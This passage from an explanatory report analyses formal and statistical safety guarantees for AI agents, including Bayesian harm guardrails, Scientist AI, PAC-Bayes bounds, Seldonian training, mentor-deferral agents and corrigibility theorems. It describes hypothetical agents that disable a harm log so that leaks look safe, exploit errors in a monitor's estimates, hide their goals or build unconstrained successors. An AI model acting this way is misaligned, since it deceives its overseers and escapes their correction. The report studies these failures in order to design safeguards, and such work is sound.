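With a cut-off of 0.1, the out-of-date theory stays because 0.25 is more than 0.1 × 0.95, but the altered directory drops out because 0.05 is less than 0.1. The prior on the truth is 1/3, so δ must be more than 0.1 / (1/3), which is 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.03, δ must be more than 0.09.

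A guardrail can be less cautious than a plain average if its cut-off is too high. Here the bound is 0.02, which is lower than the average of 0.0257 because the average still includes the altered directory. A company with a limit of 2.5% would block the email if it used the average but send it if it used the bound, even though the bound is meant to be pessimistic.

Someone who trusts the priors would say there is a 95% chance that the directory is accurate or out of date. The guarantee has a confidence of only 70% because it has to hold whichever theory is true, and for the whole time the agent runs. The company also has to fix α before it sees the posteriors. Otherwise it could choose a cut-off just above 0.05, discard the theory that the directory was altered, and claim a confidence of nearly 85%.

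### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Their bandit had ten arms, each with a random selection from ten features. The agent could see each arm's features but not the list of which features added to the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features on that list, and actual rewards varied around that average. Any combination of the ten features could be on the list, so there were 1,024 theories, all with the same prior.

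If a reward went above a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms that it expected to give high rewards, so its goal conflicted with its safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. Each guardrail estimated the chance that an arm would cause an explosion and blocked the arm if that estimate was above a limit.

| Basis of the estimate | Result |
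|---|---|
| The true theory ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| The average over all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with cheating |
| The stronger bound, α near 0 | Few deaths, but little reward because it blocked almost everything |
| The stronger bound, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |
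| The i.i.d. bound | About as cautious as the stronger bound with a low α |

Even the cheating guardrail failed at a limit of 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps amounts to a 93% chance of dying. At the same limit with α near 1, so many episodes ended early that the agent also began to lose reward.

With an intermediate α, the stronger bound did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The experiment shows a trade-off between avoiding deaths and earning reward, but it doesn't show that judging by a pessimistic theory works better than averaging. The conditions were also very favourable, because the true theory was always on the list and a computer could calculate all 1,024 posteriors exactly.

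With so many theories, the formal guarantee gives 90% confidence only if the cut-off, α, is below about one in 10,000. Above about one in 1,000, there is no guarantee. In a separate run without a guardrail, larger values of α gave estimates at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because they overestimated the risk of fairly safe arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, which are the most important for a guardrail to block, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

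### Harm and the record of harm

The guardrail learns about harm from data that include only recorded harm. Suppose two theories differ only in what H means. In one, H is 1 when personal data leaves the company, and in the other, H is 1 when the log shows that it has left. While the log works, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can help identify the correct one.

If the log misses a leak, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose the agent leaks a file by a route that the log doesn't cover. A theory on which real leaks appear in the data assigns a low probability to the clean log that follows, while the theory about recorded leaks predicts it. The posterior on the correct theory therefore falls, perhaps dramatically. An agent that could switch off the log would then look safe even while it was leaking files.

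Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. With a low enough cut-off, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories as long as the log has never failed. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail will block the first attempt because that theory's estimate of harm is high. But the protection depends on blocking that first attempt, because the data are misleading afterwards. The company must also ensure that at least one of its theories treats tampering as harmful, because this can't be learned from a clean log.

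### If the truth is not on the list

All the bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the company never considers the theory that there is an intruder, or gives it a prior of zero, no evidence can raise its probability. With i.i.d. data, the posterior then settles on the theories that best predict the observations. Those theories may still be badly wrong about harm, which is usually a small part of what they predict.

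Sometimes the posterior never settles. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. Once there have been ten more heads than tails, the posterior favours the first theory by 58 to 1. Later runs of tails reverse this, and the posterior keeps swinging from near certainty in one false theory to near certainty in the other, so at times the evidence for a false theory will seem overwhelming.

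One approach is to make the list of candidate theories very large. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow theories written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and give shorter ones a higher prior. Every known scientific model could be written this way, so they consider it reasonable to assume that the list includes a correct theory.

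This makes the true theory's prior positive but possibly tiny. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down and each bit halves its prior, the prior is about one in 10^30. For 90% confidence, the cut-off would have to be below about one in 10^31. The guardrail would then keep almost every theory that the data had not all but ruled out, probably including some that predict disaster from ordinary emails. It is easy to include the true theory by making the list long enough, but a longer list weakens the guarantee or makes the guardrail more cautious.

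Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they make a risky decision. A useful theory of the records agent could then describe only how a file might reach a stranger, and leave out the rest of the world. Nobody has yet shown that such a theory gives the same guarantee.

### Computing the bound and keeping the agent useful

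The bandit had only 1,024 theories, but no computer can compute exact posteriors over every theory someone could write down. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to estimate them. Most of the computation would happen once, during training, and the network would then produce estimates quickly whenever the agent proposed an action. They cite work on networks that do this for smaller problems, such as inferring which variables cause which. The method also requires searching for a pessimistic theory, and they warn that finding the set of theories for the stronger bound is much harder than estimating the posterior.

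Small errors in the network's estimates can change the bound a lot. If the network gave the altered directory a posterior of 2% instead of 5%, a cut-off of 0.03 would exclude that theory, and the bound would fall from 40% to 2%. An agent that learns by trial and error might also come to prefer actions for which the network's estimates are wrong. Bengio and colleagues list both problems as open.

The bound can also be too strict for the agent to do ordinary work. To keep the monthly violation probability below 1%, the company could allow 0.5% for the chance that the bound fails and 0.5% for all the month's permitted actions together. With one action per task, the limit for each action is then five in a billion. If there are only three theories with equal priors, the cut-off has to be below about 0.17%. A theory with a posterior of 0.2% would be above that cut-off, so if it put the risk of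 an ordinary email at one in a million, the agent could not send any such email.

More data may not stop the guardrail from blocking harmless actions, because some simple theories that wrongly predict harm from those actions may fit any amount of evidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but they don't yet have a bound on how much useful work the guardrail would prevent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it is too uncertain.

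### Scientist AI

Bengio has since built a research programme on the idea of a Bayesian guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could check each action that another AI proposed and block any whose estimated risk of harm was above a threshold. The paper calls for more research on whether this could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany have since committed up to $300 million to LawZero.

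The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gives the fullest account of the design. It centres on the Predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the posterior given a fixed set of data. Most of the training text would be entered as reports that somebody made a claim, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether each claim is true. If an email contains the sentence "This address is authorised", the Predictor would learn that the sender wrote those words, but it would still have to estimate whether the address is authorised. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it should have no incentive to steer events.

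The guardrail in this design compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If withholding the answer carried a 1% risk and releasing it carried a 2.57% risk, the log-odds would increase by 0.96, and the guardrail would withhold the answer if its threshold were below 0.96. For small risks, the increase depends on the ratio between them, so a rise from 1 in a million to 2.57 in a million gives almost the same result.

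This guardrail uses the Predictor's probability estimate averaged over theories, with a threshold that allows for errors. In the directory example, the averaged estimate is 2.57%, whereas the i.i.d. bound and the stronger bound with the lower cut-off both gave 40%. The 2024 bounds therefore don't directly apply to this guardrail.

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper answers a different question: how likely is training to produce a dangerous Predictor? A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem states:

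P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by their score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.1%.

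They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be one in 10^20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real share could be vastly larger, because one misunderstanding, such as reading a certain phrase as a joke, might cause thousands of the mistakes at once.

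In practice, researchers can't calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. They could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The argument also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by what is true, so a Predictor that overlooked an intruder could still count as safe if the data contained no hint of one. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

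*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that if the guardrail must be as capable as the agent it checks, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. The 2025 proposal had itself suggested that stronger guarantees might require building the agent from a Scientist AI.

So far the programme has produced a design and conditional proofs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the safety case a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. None of the work listed on LawZero's research page in November 2026 reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The only experiment listed used existing language models and found that they could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations. In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing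 power from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's core components. LawZero's claim on its home page that Scientist AI eliminates the risks caused by misalignment goes well beyond what it has shown.

An outside test gives some idea of how far today's models are from such a Predictor. A model that gave the three posteriors and three leak probabilities in the directory example should also answer 2.57% if asked directly for the chance of a leak. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models for this kind of consistency. Each model had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful, from records, and it answered each question in a separate conversation. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figure implied by its other answers by 0.08 in log-odds, or 1.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 0.12, or 1.9 points. The least consistent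 model, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged a difference of 0.37 in log-odds.

Some of the inconsistency came from the wording of the questions, so averaging several answers would reduce it. But for four of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small extent, Potash found inconsistencies that persisted across three wordings. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors, so a company could use them as a warning without knowing the right answer. Their absence is less informative, because even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, gave direct answers that missed the true probability by 0.34 in log-odds on average, or about 8 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

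Potash also left out questions whose true answers were below 10% or above 90%, because consistency would be too easy on those questions. The results therefore don't show whether any of these models can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 100 million, as a guardrail for the records agent would have to.

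## Allowing for what the system learns

A test result describes the version of an agent that took the test. The version that handles customers' files may differ because the developer used the results to choose it, it has kept learning, or it has rewritten part of its own program. The assumptions about learning, L in the original formula, have to cover all three possibilities. Learning matters even for a model that its developer has trained and frozen.

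### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose a developer trains one version of the records agent, freezes it and runs a million test tasks without a violation. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is 3 in a million. Another developer trains 1,000 versions, runs them all on the same million tasks and picks one that had no violations. The upper limit for that version is about 10 in a million, although its test result is the same.

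The difference allows for luck. If all 1,000 versions really leak five times in a million tasks, each has a 0.7% chance of a clean result, so about seven of them will get one. The developer will pick one of those seven, and a claimed limit of 3 in a million will be false. To keep the chance of such a mistake at 5%, the developer has to divide the 5% among the candidates, which leaves 0.005% for each. The limit is then the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 0.005% chance:

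p = −ln(0.05 / 1,000) / 1,000,000 ≈ 9.9 in a million

The penalty grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the limit would be 17 in a million. The developer can avoid the penalty by choosing a version with one set of tasks and testing it on a million new ones, which brings the limit back to 3 in a million. But if that version fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same new tasks, those tasks are now being used to choose a version too, so the penalty applies again.

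Training also selects one set of weights from all the sets a network could have. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible sets. If a million training tasks produced no violations, the formula above would give an upper bound of about 11,000 on the probability of a violation per task. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no probability can exceed 1 anyway. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the immense number of parameters in language models.

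### Bounds that allow for training

PAC-Bayes bounds treat some versions as more plausible than others. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing any data, the developer gives each possible version h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Each version then gets a share of the permitted 5% in proportion to its weight. For a version with no violations in n training tasks, the 95% limit is:

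(ln(1/P(h)) + 3) / n

With 1,000 equally weighted versions, ln(1/P(h)) is 6.9, which gives the same limit as before, 9.9 in a million. A version with a prior weight of one in 20 would have a limit of 6 in a million.

The general bound also works when the training data contain violations:

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((2 + √(2n)) / β)] / n

Here r̂ is the violation rate in training and r is the rate in use. Q is the distribution over versions that the developer ends up with, and KL(Q ‖ P) measures how much it differs from the prior P. If the developer settles on one version h, KL(Q ‖ P) is ln(1/P(h)). The left-hand side applies the same measure to the two rates, and when r̂ is zero it is almost exactly r. The bound holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − β, so the developer can look at the data before choosing Q.

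In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use an equivalent form of this bound for models that judge whether other models' answers are safe. They give more prior weight to versions with shorter descriptions. To get a short description, they freeze an existing model, train a tiny add-on, round the add-on's numbers to a few possible values and compress the result. For one model with 8 billion parameters, an add-on could take 576 bits, of which 512 recorded how the numbers in each layer had been scaled. Using one scale for all the layers cut the total to 80 bits.

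With a million clean training tasks, their formula would limit the records agent's violation rate to about 420 in a million for a 576-bit add-on and 73 in a million for an 80-bit one. These limits need no separate test data, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. A company with plenty of tasks would get a much lower limit, 3 in a million, by setting aside a million for testing. Lamb and colleagues obtained useful bounds for five judge models on four benchmarks, and found that the add-on's complexity mattered more than the size of the underlying model.

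The bound has several requirements:

- The developer must fix the prior, including the frozen model, without using the training data.
- The training tasks must be independent draws from the mix that the system will meet in use.
- The score for each task must lie between 0 and 1.
- The description must include every choice made after seeing the data. Recording which of 1,000 configurations the developer picked takes 10 more bits, which adds about 7 in a million to the limit in the example.

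An engineer can also treat whole environments as the independent draws. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, trained a simulated ground robot on 1,000 random obstacle courses. Their bound guaranteed that the robot would cross at least 87.9% of new courses without a collision, on average. For a small drone the figure was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. They only needed to be able to sample from the distribution of courses, without describing it.

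This is attractive for a vendor whose customers all have different mail systems, but the number of environments severely limits how strong the guarantee can be. Even if none of 1,000 companies has a leak, the 95% upper limit on the share of companies with a leak is still about 0.3%. The guarantee is also an average, so we can't infer much from it about a company under attack.

### Returning a model only if it passes a test

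Some training methods have a test built in. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies:

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the training algorithm and a(D) is the model it produces. The user chooses g, a measure of bad behaviour that is above zero when the model is unacceptable. For the records agent, g could be the violation rate minus one in 100 million. The usual design has four steps:

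1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

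In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. A standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. It estimated the results of every dosing policy from the same data and picked the one that looked best. This method favours policies whose estimates happen to be better than their true results. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements after one to five months of data.

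Like any confidence level, the guarantee limits how often the procedure goes wrong, but it doesn't give the chance that a particular returned model is acceptable. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the guarantee, because the definition counts that result as safe.

The choice of statistical test matters a great deal when violations are rare. Many of these algorithms use Student's t-test, which adds a margin to the average based on how much the results vary. If 4,000 test tasks produce no violations, the results don't vary, so the t-test gives an upper limit of exactly zero. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,300. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, is always valid but very loose here. Its limit is 0.12% even after a million tasks without a violation. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions,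 such as the t-test's assumption of a bell curve.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then required the average harm score to pass a t-test. They allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and saw none in 30 trials. That puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under their 10% limit. Their proof assumes that users' prompts don't change after training. Because the test concerns an average, a model could pass despite giving a few very harmful answers.

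According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), other researchers have extended the approach to environments that change over time, and to improving a policy from recorded data without doing worse than the old policy on any chosen measure. None of these tests reduces the number of trials needed to rule out rare violations, so the records agent would still need its 300 million trials without a violation.

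### Why learning on the job is dangerous

An agent that learns while it works can sometimes find out what an action does only by trying it. If the records agent doesn't know whether outsiders can open a shared folder, it could test this by saving a customer's file there. If they could, the agent might learn never to do so again, but the file would already have leaked. Suppose the agent tries something new in 1% of its tasks, and one in 1,000 of these experiments leaks a file. The experiments would then cause ten leaks a month, however careful the agent was in its other tasks.

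An agent cannot solve this problem in general on its own. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* cites a proof that any agent certain to end up acting optimally in every possible environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. An agent that must keep a rule while learning therefore needs some outside knowledge.

One kind is a model of how the environment responds. If the model is reliable, engineers can use one of the shields described earlier to block every action that could lead to a violation, and the agent can experiment freely with the rest. Another is a fallback that always works. For a drone, this might be an emergency stop or flying in a circle. Majumdar and colleagues warn, however, that requiring such a manoeuvre can make a robot extremely conservative. The records agent's fallback could be to hand the message to a clerk.

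A fallback can also be a whole policy that people already trust. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy and an improved but untried one. Their agent draws actions from a mixture of the two, and a cap limits how much more likely any action can be than under the safe policy. To choose the cap, they reweight data from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each setting. They start with the most cautious setting and loosen it only while the estimated risk at every setting checked so far stays within the user's limit. Choosing the loosest cap that looked safe would favour underestimates of risk, just as choosing the best of 1,000 models does.

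The cap works like the earlier limit M on how much more common a case can become, so a cap of ten allows at most ten times the safe policy's violation rate for a single action. The capped policy also cannot take any action that the safe policy never takes. The limit on violations loosens quickly over long tasks, because a cap of 1.1 on each of 50 successive actions allows the violation rate for the whole task to rise by a factor of 117. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same.

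Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical questions, on choosing which data to collect, and on designing biological molecules. A moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the molecules, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. That benefit is available only where some failures are acceptable.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Ebtekar and Cohen, gives the agent one or more mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. The agent keeps a weighted list of possible environments, as in the Bayesian harm bounds, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the list also includes environments where the reward falls to −L, a large negative number.

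While the work is familiar, long experience makes such a fall look unlikely. After something unprecedented, the agent has no data to rule it out. If q is the probability it gives to receiving −L from then on, its expected reward is at most:

1 − (L + 1)q

A mentor takes over whenever the expected reward is −1 or less. When L is 999, a q of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over. The agent has a lot to lose from trying a new plan and little to gain, because its rewards are already near the top of the range it considers possible.

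Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them without experimenting itself. The chance of a takeover starting at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 1% at step one million, and takeovers get longer over time. If the agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's, a takeover at step one million lasts 23 steps, so mentors would still be in control nearly a fifth of the time.

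Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also limit how often the agent expects to hand over for safety:

expected handovers ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example above, and w is the prior weight of the true environment. If that environment takes 100 bits to describe and so has a weight of one in 2^100, the limit is about 690,000 steps over the agent's whole life.

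Their safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise from the agent's history and its latest action. For a given event, let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event through its own reward-seeking before a mentor has caused it. The company wouldn't have to list every dangerous event in advance, because the theorem covers every event with a short enough program.

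The required L doubles with every bit needed to recognise the event. For an event that takes 100 bits, L has to exceed 10^30, and the limit on handovers then rises above 10^32, which is too high to matter in practice. If L is only just large enough, a single mistake by a mentor, such as a clerk mailing a file to a stranger, ends the guarantee for that event. The guarantee also doesn't cover a leak that never appears in the agent's history.

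The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation. The agent would avoid helpful novelties along with harmful ones. They add that it might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

### How learning errors enter a bound

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) analyses what happens when an agent has learned its safety goals imperfectly. The agent is meant to be corrigible, which means people can always correct it or shut it down. Its objective combines five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing on safety.

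The first theorem covers a single decision, in which the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. If the scores are exactly right and the agent maximises their weighted sum, it always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. For the records agent, a person would have to approve a million tasks a month. The theorem also doesn't rule out a leak that the person approves by mistake. Nayebi separately proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent properties, and has to assume a vigilant human to prove that an agent has both.

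A second theorem allows for errors:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_plan + 4 ε_model)

The agent fails if it lies, does something irreversible or doesn't wait. ε_plan is how far the agent's choices fall short of the best possible total score, and ε_model is the error in the score it has learned. The Δs are safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights. If all three margins are 1 and both errors are 0.001, the bound is 1.5% for one decision.

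The paper's abstract describes ε as a mean-squared error, but in the theorem ε_model must be the largest error on any possible history. If an agent's learned scores are excellent on average but badly wrong for one strange email, its ε_model is large. Tests on typical emails wouldn't reveal that error, so to use the bound, the company still has to find the worst input.

The third theorem extends the result to T rounds, in which the agent may also create other agents that inherit its five scores. The bound then includes the factor:

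1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

The theorem requires every margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is more than the sum of the four safety weights. One margin is smaller than the lowest weight, so S is more than four times that margin, and γ must be below 1/9. The factor therefore grows more than ninefold with every round and exceeds 400 million after ten. To keep the probability of failure over ten rounds below 1%, the rest of the formula would have to be smaller than about one in 40 billion. A γ that low also describes an agent that barely plans ahead. The theorem shows how errors add up, but it gives no useful figure for an agent that works for a month.

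### Systems that rewrite themselves

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can alter an agent in any way, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses the halting problem, as in the earlier example of a program that emails out the customer table. Designers who want a guarantee for a self-rewriting system therefore have to restrict what it can rewrite.

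Goertzel's GOLEM design of 2010 keeps a few simple parts fixed and lets the system replace the rest. It runs as follows:

1. A Searcher looks for new programs that the system could use to choose its actions.
2. A Predictor estimates how likely each program is to lead to each possible future.
3. A Goal Evaluator, which sits outside the rest of the system, scores how well each future meets the goal.
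4. A fixed Metaprogram installs the program with the best chance of achieving the goal.

The Metaprogram also looks for better Searchers and Predictors. A hard-wired Tester checks how well each new Predictor would have predicted the system's past. The goal includes preserving this whole arrangement, so a program that would dismantle it should get a low score.

Goertzel never proved his conjecture that such a system would keep its goals if the Goal Evaluator works and nobody alters the hardware. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* he mentioned some sketched proofs, but he called the theorems "pretty weak" and did not include the proofs.

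Goertzel thought that building an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes, while keeping to the goal's original spirit, was probably harder than preserving a fixed goal. If the evaluator is also a GOLEM, it needs another evaluator, and the chain has to end with something that isn't a GOLEM, such as a person or fixed code. Goertzel first suggested using a narrow AI system as the evaluator. After Abram Demski questioned this in an email discussion, Goertzel changed the design so that the Searcher could also learn faster approximations of the evaluator.

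Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't bound the violation probability. The Metaprogram picks the program that looks best out of many, so it will favour programs whose risks the Predictor underestimates. The Tester can catch only errors that would have shown up in the past. A rewritten system could also keep its goal and still fail to achieve it, like Goertzel's "internally" Friendly AI.

Goertzel later returned to goal stability. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed goals about how a system's other goals may change. As Goertzel explains in *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), each deliberate change had to bring the system closer to its intended goals. His newer version also covers accidental damage, and it lets a change move the system away from its goals if repairs bring it back afterwards. In a simple case,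 repair multiplies the distance d from the goal by c, and the next change adds up to s:

new d ≤ c × d + s

If c is ½ and s is 1, a system that starts on target never gets more than 2 away from it, however often it changes. Without repair, c is 1, and the distance can reach 100 after 100 changes, even though each change is small.

Goertzel proposes measuring this by deleting a goal from a copy of a system and timing how quickly the goal comes back. He says the mathematics is done but the experiments are still to come. The distance also doesn't measure how often a system breaks its rules. If an agent's violation rate rises from one in a million tasks to one in 100,000, its behaviour has changed on only nine tasks in a million, which a general measure of distance could easily miss. A system that regrows its goals would presumably also regrow a wrongly learned goal.

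### When an update voids an earlier estimate

Most updates are less dramatic. A developer trains an existing model on some new examples, often for a narrow purpose, but the effects can extend beyond it. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a small Qwen model had a harmfulness score of 0.35 after safety training. Further training to classify film reviews or news stories raised the score to about 0.55, and training on school mathematics raised it to 0.64. Researchers often mix some harmful examples into the new training data in tests like these, so the harmless subjects may not explain the whole increase.

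Models trained with Vaccine and Booster, two methods designed to preserve safety, ended with higher harmfulness scores than a model trained with no protection. A third method, SafeLoRA, kept the score at about 0.36, but mainly because the model learned almost nothing from the training. It solved only 13.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 17% before any training and 63% after ordinary training.

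A company therefore can't assume that an update affects only the subject of the new examples. Retraining isn't the only change that matters, either. Lamb and colleagues require the model being judged to keep the same weights, the same standing instructions and the same method of choosing words, and to receive prompts from the same distribution. If any of these changes alters the cases that the judge sees, they say that the bound needs recalculating. The same reasoning applies to the records agent:

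| Change since the tests | Effect on the earlier limit |
|---|---|
| Developer retrains the model | Void, unless something limits how much its behaviour can change |
| Company edits the standing instructions or the randomness setting | Void, with the same exception |
| Agent saves notes from past tasks | Holds only if the tests covered agents with notes like these |
| Mix of tasks changes | Needs one of the earlier bounds for a limited shift |

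The agent's weights stay frozen, so it is easy to overlook that it still learns through its notes. If an attacker persuades the agent to record that an outside address belongs to a colleague, every later task starts from a false belief. Tests that start with no notes would miss this.

A proof about the mail filter still holds after all four changes, as long as nobody alters the filter or adds a way around it. An old test result can also remain useful after retraining if the company caps how far the new version's behaviour can differ from the old version's. If the cap ensures that no possible course of a complete task becomes more than twice as likely, the old upper limit on the chance of rule-breaking doubles. Without a cap, the company can keep the old version running until the new one has passed its own tests.

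Frequent updates increase the number of those tests each version needs. If the company retrains the agent every month and wants to be 95% confident that all 12 of a year's limits are correct, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. Each version then needs 5.5 million clean tests, rather than 3 million, to support a limit of one in a million. An agent that updates itself after every task might go through a million versions a month, and each would need about 17 million clean tests. For such an agent, the company needs a safeguard that holds for every version the learning could produce.

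## Predicting behaviour in environments that were never tested

A company may know that its agent's environment is about to change but be unable to test the agent in the new one first. For example, the records agent might have to keep working while engineers replace the staff directory. The earlier bounds for a limited shift cover changes in how often familiar cases occur, so they don't help if the same action now has different consequences.

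Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer could predict about an agent's behaviour in an environment where it was never tested. They assumed that the observer has unlimited data from the old environment and that the agent always chooses what it judges best. Even then, the observer often can't rule out any of the agent's options in the new environment.

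### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and hidden random factors. In a causal model of the records agent's work, whether a file leaks might depend on the address the agent chose, whether the directory was working, and hidden factors such as who left the company that week.

An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the rule for the variable Z with the fixed value z. This differs from waiting for Z to take that value by itself. If the directory tends to fail when the whole network is overloaded, records of past failures mix the effects of the failure and the overload. An engineer who switches the directory off on a quiet day sees only the effect of the directory being off.

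Bellot and colleagues make three main assumptions about the agent:

- It acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 for how well things turn out, and the observer can see it.
- Its model is "grounded" in the training environment, meaning that it gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision there.
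- It knows about the change. (An agent that received the same inputs as before, with no hint of a change, would choose as before.)

The observer knows what followed each decision in training but can't look inside the agent, and many different models usually fit the data. For two decisions a and b, let Δ be the expected utility of a minus that of b in the changed environment, according to the agent's model. The observer can rule out b if, for some alternative a:

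min Δ > 0

The minimum is over every model that fits the data, so the agent would prefer a to b whichever of those models it had. If b breaks the rule, the agent will not choose it. If the observer can't rule out b, the theory gives no upper bound below 100% on the chance that the agent chooses it.

### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Z is the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which the system can't tell apart. The system will soon treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows which patients get better under each treatment, according to two models the system might have.

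| Patient type | Z without the drug | Without the drug, both models (treatment 0 / 1) | With the drug, model A (0 / 1) | With the drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
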